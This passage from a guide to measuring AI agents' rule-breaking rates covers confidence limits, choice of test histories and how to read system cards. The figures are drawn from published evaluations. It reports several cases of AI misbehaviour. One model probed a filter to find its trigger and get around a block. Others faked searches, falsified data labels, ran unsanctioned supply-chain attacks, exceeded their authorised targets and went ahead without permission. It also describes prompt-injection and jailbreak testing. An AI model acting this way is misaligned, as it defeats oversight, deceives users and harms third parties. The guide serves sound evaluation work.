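A team can test late turns more cheaply by having the model continue from the record of an earlier session. Suppose the first finished draft usually comes at around turn 150. If the team supplies histories that end at turn 145 and lets the assistant continue for ten turns, 299 runs take 2,990 new turns, compared with about 46,300 if every run started from the beginning. The model still has to read each history, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in turns.

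The resulting claim covers only those ten turns. If the team doesn't know which part of a 200-turn task is risky, it has to test the whole task. Testing five stretches of 40 turns, with 299 runs of each without a failure, takes as many new turns as running 299 complete episodes. The method saves work only if the team knows which turns matter or already has the recordings.

OpenAI has tried a version of this on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They cut real conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and graded that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in public use, and later measured how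 often it did.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset of disallowed content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests built from difficult prompts. It was less successful at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

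The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, the researchers' term for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. Differences between the test environment and the real service caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using another model's conversations therefore reduced accuracy only modestly here, but the two models were closely related, and each test covered only one response. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

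Agents pose a harder problem, because the files and services they used may have changed since the recording. OpenAI tried simulating the results of tool calls, using about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used Codex, its coding agent. A second model generated the results for the new agent's tool calls, drawing on the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated continuations and picked which was real. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that the simulations can look realistic to another model, but it doesn't guarantee that the failure rate they produce is right.

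Recorded histories also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of continued ones.

The choice of histories can bias the results. Suppose headquarters starts its new version from turn 30 of the old version's clean episodes. This excludes the ten tasks in which the old version sent orders, which may be the ones where the new version is most likely to send them too. The team can include those episodes by cutting each one off before its first breach. The new version might also have acted differently at turn 5 and never reached the situation at turn 30.

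A history that already contains a breach can also make results hard to interpret. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models invented transcripts in which an agent had already done something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or reading data without permission. Recent models refused to continue the misconduct far more often than older ones. They may have better dispositions, or they may have recognised that they didn't write the transcript. If they recognised this, their refusals would be weak evidence of what they would do after a breach of their own.

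Repeated continuations of one history form a cluster, so for a claim about supply tasks in general, each of the 299 continuations should come from a different history. The method is most defensible for examining known danger points, with full-length runs used to estimate the overall rate.

### How many times to repeat each scenario

Writing a new scenario may cost much more than running an old one again, but repeats add less evidence. The best number of repeats, m, balances the two:

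m = √[(cost of a scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The formula comes from minimising the total cost for a given precision, using the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The best number of repeats per scenario rises with the cost of each scenario and falls as runs of the same scenario become more similar.

Suppose a scenario costs 40 times as much to write as to run, and ρ is 0.43, as in the example of 50 scenarios with ten runs each. The formula gives about seven runs per scenario. To match the evidence from 299 independent episodes, the team would need:

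| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Total cost, in units of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 12,259 |
| 3 | 186 | 558 | 7,998 |
| 7 | 153 | 1,071 | 7,191 |
| 20 | 138 | 2,760 | 8,280 |

Anything from three to twenty repeats costs roughly the same, so the team doesn't need precise figures. However many repeats it runs, it needs at least about 129 scenarios. If longer tasks made each run five times as expensive, the best number of repeats would fall from seven to three.

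In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, the gains from repeated answers also level off. Four answers per question cut the variance of the average score by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. That pattern implies a ρ of roughly 0.7, so further repeats would add little.

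These results concern ability, and ρ could be quite different for rule-breaking. A test with no failures provides no estimate of it. In the worst case, each scenario either always provokes a breach or never does, so repeating it adds no information. A team with no failures to estimate ρ from should therefore run each scenario once and use as many scenarios as it can.

### Certifying risk over a stated distribution

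A zero-failure claim applies only to the kinds of episode the team sampled. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) makes this limit explicit. Its method, C3LLM, starts with a written rule for generating conversations and estimates the chance that a conversation generated by that rule will contain a catastrophic response.

The main tests covered 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. The method works as follows:

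1. For each goal, collect 100 questions that are related to it but less harmful, and link pairs of questions with similar meanings.
2. Choose a rule for moving between questions. One rule picks them at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Two others follow the links, with or without a requirement to end close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapts to the model, tending to move towards the goal when it answers and away from it when it refuses.
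3. Use the rule to generate 50 independent conversations with the model.
4. Have another model, GPT-4o, judge whether any response in each conversation reveals the harmful information.
5. Calculate an exact 95% interval from the number of conversations that fail.

The conversation is the sampling unit, so the turns within it don't need to be independent of one another. The method also works with the adaptive attacker, because the attacker follows the same rule in every conversation.

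For cybercrime goals, DeepSeek-R1's median interval under the random rule with jailbreaks ran from 72% to 94%. Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest, from 0% to 7.1%. No model could achieve an upper limit below 7.1%, because that is the result of 50 conversations without a failure. Lowering it to 1% would take 368 conversations without a failure for each goal and rule. The method as run can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but not that one is safe enough for a commander who needs a limit of 1%.

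Wang and colleagues also found that sending the same questions one at a time often gave much lower failure rates than their conversations did. They acknowledge that the two rates aren't directly comparable, and a conversation gives the model more chances to fail.

The certificate applies only to the written rule, so an attacker who asks a question outside the set of 100, or moves between questions differently, could succeed more often. The intervals are also calculated as if GPT-4o's judgments were correct.

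*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for setting a lower limit on the probability of a harmful response when such responses are very rare. Ordinary sampling finds none and gives a lower limit of zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful text and corrects for the steering, which yields a lower limit above zero. This helps to prove that a danger exists, but a headquarters that wants to show that the danger is small needs an upper limit.

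For the logistics assistant, the rule might draw tasks at random from past supply requests, keep urgent ones in their usual proportion, and include an impatient officer in one task in ten. Readers could then see what the claim covers, and a second team could repeat the test with new tasks drawn by the same rule.

### The shortage of long test tasks

The calculations assume that the team can find enough long tasks, but even specialists have few. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were expected to take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

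Suppose an agent completed all 31 long tasks six times each without breaking a rule. If the 186 runs were independent, they would support an upper limit of 1.6% per task. If each task either always or never provoked a breach, the runs would count as only 31 observations, and the limit would be 9.2%. Both limits are far above 0.1%. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a supply officer would also have reason to doubt that the result applied to fuel orders.

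METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the longest available tasks at 30 hours of human work and says it is difficult to go further. METR's November update includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's announcement of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still says capabilities are getting harder to measure.

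Borrowing tasks from other public tests is difficult because few state how long their tasks take. *The Horizon Gap* checked about fifteen well-known tests of agents and found that only GAIA clearly reported human completion times for each difficulty level.

Human time is also only a rough guide to the length of an agent's run. METR's figures measure difficulty, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A team worried about late turns should count the agent's turns, since a task that takes a person a day might take an agent only a few dozen turns.

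Joining short tasks together is a partial substitute for running one long task. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. For testing dispositions, though, a chain of supply requests in one session can show whether the assistant forgets that it is banned from sending orders. It can't reproduce failures that arise when an early decision in one large task causes trouble much later.

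### A plan for the logistics assistant

Headquarters has said that it will accept a 5% chance of an unauthorised order per mission of 50 tasks. Suppose that 45 of those tasks take about 40 turns and the other five take about 200. Headquarters also has an archive of several thousand past supply requests. The team could plan the test of the new version as follows:

1. **State the claim.** "At most 5% of missions will contain an attempt to send an order without approval, with 95% confidence, if their tasks resemble those in the archive." This implies a limit of about 0.1% per task.
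2. **Choose the tasks.** Draw requests at random from the archive, nine short ones for every long one, and leave out any that the developer used while rewriting the instructions. If the coming operation will have more urgent requests than usual, raise their share in the test to match.
3. **Run tasks at full length.** Use the complete system, including the software that summarises the history. Set the budget at 300 turns, so that a struggling run can continue past 200.
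4. **Run each request once.** Preparing an archived request costs little more than running it, so repeats are poor value. Reset the stock database and every shared service between runs.
5. **Count attempts automatically.** The log records every call to the sending tool, so a program can find the breaches without a grader's false alarms. The tool should accept each order and deliver it nowhere.
6. **Fix the size of the test.** Run 3,596 tasks and accept the assistant if all are clean. After exactly one failure, run another 1,273 and accept it if those are clean. After a second failure at any point, stop and reject it.

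A test that allows no failures would take 2,921 tasks. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would pass it only 56% of the time, compared with 76% under the two-stage plan. Under either plan, an assistant that only just fails to meet the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The first stage takes about 201,000 turns, ten times as many as the original test. A bad version would use few of them. If the new version still failed in 2% of tasks, the second failure would come after about 100 tasks on average. If none of the about 360 long tasks failed, they would also support a separate upper limit of 0.8% on the failure rate per long task. The team should check this limit against the commander's needs if an operation could consist mainly of long tasks.

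The team should also run about five whole missions, with the tasks in sequence and a shared stock database, to look for faults that carry over from one task to another. These runs can't replace those of separate tasks, because even if all five missions finish without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate per mission is still 45%.

After one failure, the team first checks that it meets the plan's definition. The team can't discard a run just for having an unusual request, since the archive includes unusual requests. The team then leaves the assistant unchanged and begins the second stage with new requests.

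Meanwhile, the team can rerun the failed task 50 times, without adding the results to the main count. If the assistant often repeats the failure, the team should search the archive for similar requests. If the assistant never repeats it, the original failure still counts.

If the developer changes the assistant to fix the problem, the count of clean runs goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The next test also needs new requests, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

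If headquarters can run only 360 tasks, a test with no failures would support an upper limit of 34% on the chance of a failure per mission. Headquarters could then fall back on removing the sending tool or having the depot confirm every order.

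## Reporting a failure rate and checking someone else's

If a test team reports only a single percentage, a reader can't convert it to another unit. The conversion depends on how long the episodes were and how the failures were distributed among them, which the team knows but the reader doesn't.

### What a report has to state

Seven items make the conversion possible. The example shows them for the headquarters' original log, assuming that each task produced four finished drafts and that nine of the ten first breaches came after turn 20.

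| Item | Entry for the logistics assistant | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Any attempt to send an order without an officer's approval, successful or not | Check that the count covers the conduct that matters |
| The three units | Scored by turn, sampled by episode, reported by episode: 10 of 500 failed, or 2% | See which other rates are comparable |
| Total exposure | 20,000 turns and 2,000 finished drafts, with 30 breaches | Calculate a rate per turn (0.15%) or per draft (1.5%) |
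| Spread of episode lengths | All 500 episodes lasted 40 turns | See whether short tasks supply most of the evidence |
| Failures by position | First breaches: 1 in turns 1–20 and 9 in turns 21–40 | Check whether the hazard is constant |
| Independent clusters | 500 different tasks, each run once from a clean start; 10 contained a failure | Calculate an interval (1.0% to 3.6% per episode) |
| Longest episode | 40 turns | See where the evidence stops |

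The commander can use these entries to calculate the 64% risk for a mission of 50 such tasks, but not a rate for 200-turn tasks, because the evidence covers only the first 40 turns.

The report should give counts as well as percentages. A rate of 2% could mean 1 failure in 50 episodes, with an interval of 0.05% to 10.6%, or 200 in 10,000, with an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. The report should also count both failures and failing episodes, since the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July exercise came from only ten runs. When episode lengths vary, it should give more than their average. Episodes in the headquarters' second test averaged 25 turns, but each lasted 10, 30 or 100.

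The report should also give the model's version, instructions and tools, and any safeguards the team switched off. A reader can check the arithmetic without these details, but needs them to judge whether the rate applies to the system on offer.

### How harmless queries flatter a rate

Suppose a supplier adds 20,000 one-turn queries to the headquarters' log, such as questions about how many trucks a depot has. None of them gives the assistant an order to send, so the number of breaches stays at 30.

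| Measure | Original log | With 20,000 added queries |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Rate per turn | 0.15% | 0.075% |
| Episodes, counting each query as one | 500 | 20,500 |
| Rate per episode | 2% | 0.05% |
| Mission risk calculated from the episode rate | 64% | 2.4% |
| Rate per finished draft | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The rate per turn has halved, but a mission still contains 50 supply tasks and is as risky as before. The rate per episode falls even further, to about a fortieth of its old value, so a supplier who switches from turns to episodes hasn't necessarily solved the problem. Only the rate per draft is unaffected, because the added queries contain no drafts.

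A careful reader can notice the dilution in several ways:

- The average episode is just under two turns long, although a supply task takes 40.
- There is one finished draft for every 20 turns, where the original log had one for every ten.
- All ten failing episodes belong to the 2.4% of episodes that are longer than one turn.
- The rate has halved since the previous report, but the number of breaches hasn't changed.

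If the report gives neither episode lengths nor counts, none of these checks is possible, which is itself a reason for caution. The remedy is to recalculate the rate using only the episodes in which the assistant had something to send.

A diluted failure rate can be honest. If staff really do ask 20,000 simple questions for every 500 supply tasks, 0.075% is the correct rate for the service as a whole. But a commander planning supply tasks needs the rate for those tasks alone.

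### Rates from ordinary use

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on the model's use inside the company, along with some test transcripts. Monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of "monitored completions".

A completion is usually one model response, so the unit is close to a turn. The passage doesn't give the number of completions, the number of sessions they came from, or how often the model met a restriction it could try to get around. If every turn had an independent 0.01% chance of an attempt, 0.4% of 40-turn tasks and 18% of 2,000-turn missions would contain at least one. The real figures could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher in work where the model often meets restrictions.

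It is also unclear how the monitoring counted an attempt that took several responses. In one case, a filter wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the filter on parts of its input until it found the trigger, then looked for a way around the block. The monitoring could have counted this as one failing completion or as many.

The card also reports average scores from an automated behavioural audit, which are not failure rates. Anthropic had an investigator model probe Opus 5 in about 1,600 scenarios, twice each. A judge model then scored each investigation out of 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour. An average can rise because many investigations went slightly wrong or because a few went badly wrong, so it can't be converted into a probability of failure. The investigator can also restart a conversation, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic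 says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions a "low rate of overall misaligned behavior" without giving a denominator. Readers should find the measurement behind a phrase like that before quoting it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives fuller counts. OpenAI took recorded sessions of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models each produce the final turn. A monitor graded those turns for misbehaviour and flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 is the level for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

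Both models faced the same tasks, so this is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on the final turn of such tasks. The result held when OpenAI removed the cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. But 0.063% is a rate per final turn, not per task, even though its denominator is a number of tasks. Other models produced the earlier turns, so the figure leaves out anything Astra might have done in them. A commander who used it to predict the risk over 50 tasks would get about 3%, but that would cover only the last turn of each task.

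Here, the choice of which events to count affects the rate even more than the unit does. The monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's turns at severity 1 or 2, for faults such as overstated confidence. The rate for the same 54,218 tasks is therefore either 0.06% or more than 200 times as high, depending on what counts as misbehaviour.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to generalising about alignment from figures on everyday tasks. The objection is fair for rare and serious failures, because everyday tasks may rarely give a model a reason to commit them. It doesn't undermine the narrower finding that one model was flagged less often than another on the same work.

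Some of the card's other tests report results per message. In its mental health tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and the score is the share of the model's messages that break no rule. Like any rate per turn, this score doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many. If a model scored 99% in conversations with 20 model messages each, anything from 1% to 20% of the conversations could contain a message that breaks a rule.

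### The same attacks counted two ways

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 shows what a reader gains from a second unit. It reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and Anthropic counted both the attempts that succeeded and the scenarios with at least one success:

| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
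|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Mythos 5, coding, with an extra safeguard | 0.41% | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Opus 5 has almost the same failure rate per attempt in the first two rows, but all its failures in computer use came from a single scenario. The developer might be able to fix that one weakness, whereas the coding failures are spread over a third of the scenarios.

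Whether the extra safeguard appears to help Mythos 5 depends on the unit of analysis. With the safeguard, fewer attempts succeeded, but more scenarios were broken into at least once. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a supplier could truthfully report either an improvement or a decline.

Neither column predicts how often attacks will succeed in real use. The attacker had practised on these same scenarios against earlier models, and a real attacker might get one try or thousands. The tests also measure resistance to attack, so they don't show how often a model breaks rules unprovoked.

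### Rates per run

Most published tests of agents count runs, including the five below, which each compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The first three are by OpenAI, with both models at their highest reasoning setting. The fourth is by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the fifth is by AISI. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

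| What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a second model's refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way past a warning or access barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted service during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack on software outside the task's scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

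Astra does better in the first four tests and much worse in the fifth. All the rates are per run, so converting units can't resolve the disagreement. The tests tempt the models in different ways, and none of them measures a general tendency to exceed authority.

Seeing only one test could easily mislead a buyer. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on difficult or impossible tasks Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This appears to be the planted-service test, for which the card gives 55.4% rather than 48%, perhaps because the reasoning setting differed. The card also warns that the zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority.

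In the first two tests, the run begins just after the model has met a refusal or a barrier, so the results are rates per demand, like those for a safety valve. If one supply task in 20 met such a barrier, Astra's 19% would come to about 1% of tasks. That conversion requires knowing how often barriers occur.

Apollo's figures come from 17 failures in 10,000 runs for Astra and 36 in 100 for Sol. The large number of runs gives a narrow interval for Astra's failure rate, 0.10% to 0.27%, but that interval applies only to one simulated task. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra also mentioned being tested in its reasoning. Apollo therefore believes the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

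AISI's rates come from a simulation with the filters that block hacking switched off. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the test, says those filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals from them.

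Runs in this test also varied in length, up to 200 turns, and the model directing the simulation sometimes went back to an earlier point and tried a different approach. The 29.2% is therefore neither a rate per turn nor exactly the chance that one uninterrupted episode will contain an attack.

OpenAI's card includes other counts from AISI's testing of Astra. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The wording of the instructions changed the rate by a factor of 30, more than the difference between Astra and Sol. I can't reconcile the 12% with the 29.2%. AISI's paper describes more than one set of scenarios, which may explain the gap, but an average of the two figures wouldn't describe any one test.

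The paper also says AISI ran each scenario five times. If that applies to the 499 samples, they cover about 100 scenarios, and the 60 failures could have come from as few as 12 of them or as many as 60. A headquarters would want to know how many scenarios produced failures, because it could avoid a few dangerous situations more easily than many.

Another percentage in the card has an unclear denominator. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead although it had received only automated replies. If the 27% refers only to the cases in which Astra asked, this behaviour occurred in about 22% of all cases rather than 27%.

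Runs of the same task can differ greatly in length. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. If both had the same small chance of breaking a rule in each hour, GPT-6 Astra would fail in nearly three times as many runs because it works more slowly.

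The term for a failure can be as vague as the term for the unit. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs in AISI's hacking tests, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI defines cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that is a shortcut to the goal. This includes both minor shortcuts and attacks on someone else's system, so readers can't tell from the rates which model's cheating was more dangerous.

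### Questions for a supplier

Suppose a supplier tells a defence acceptance officer that its assistant sends unauthorised orders in only 0.075% of responses. The officer should ask for the counts behind the rate and then put these questions:

| Question | Answer that should stop the claim from being used |
|---|---|
| What did you count as a failure? | The count omits blocked attempts, or other conduct that the commander needs to know about |
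| How many tasks did the responses come from, and how many of those tasks contained a failure? | The supplier doesn't know |
| In how many responses could the assistant have sent an order? | The sending tool was unavailable for much of the test, and the supplier can't separate that part |
| How many test tasks were as long as ours? | None |
| How did you choose the tasks? | The supplier picked them after seeing the results, or the developer had used them to tune the assistant |
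| Is this the system you will deliver? | The model, instructions, tools or safeguards have changed since the test |
| How did you check the grader? | Nobody reviewed a sample of the responses that it passed |
| May we see the log? | No, and no independent tester has seen it either |

OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in workplace tests. The full card gives misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of Astra's tests and 18.8% of Sol's. When both models received the policy that tells them when to ask the user for confirmation, which is the default for users, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra's rate is lower in both cases, but Sol's is about 5.5 times as high in the first comparison and about 2.7 times as high in the configuration that customers get.

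Other answers, such as a small number of failing tasks or signs that the model often identified the task as a possible test, should lower the officer's confidence without ruling the claim out. A claim that fails one of these questions may still be good for a narrower purpose. For instance, if no test task was longer than 40 turns, the rate might support using the assistant for short tasks only.

A stopped claim means that the number can't support the decision, but it isn't evidence that the assistant is dangerous. Suppose the supplier knows that its 40,000 responses included 500 supply tasks and 30 unauthorised orders, but not which tasks the orders came from. The risk of at least one unauthorised order in a mission of 50 tasks would be about 10% if all 30 came from one task, and about 95% if they came from 30 different tasks. That range is too wide for the officer to make a decision, but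 the supplier can narrow it by counting the failing tasks in the log.
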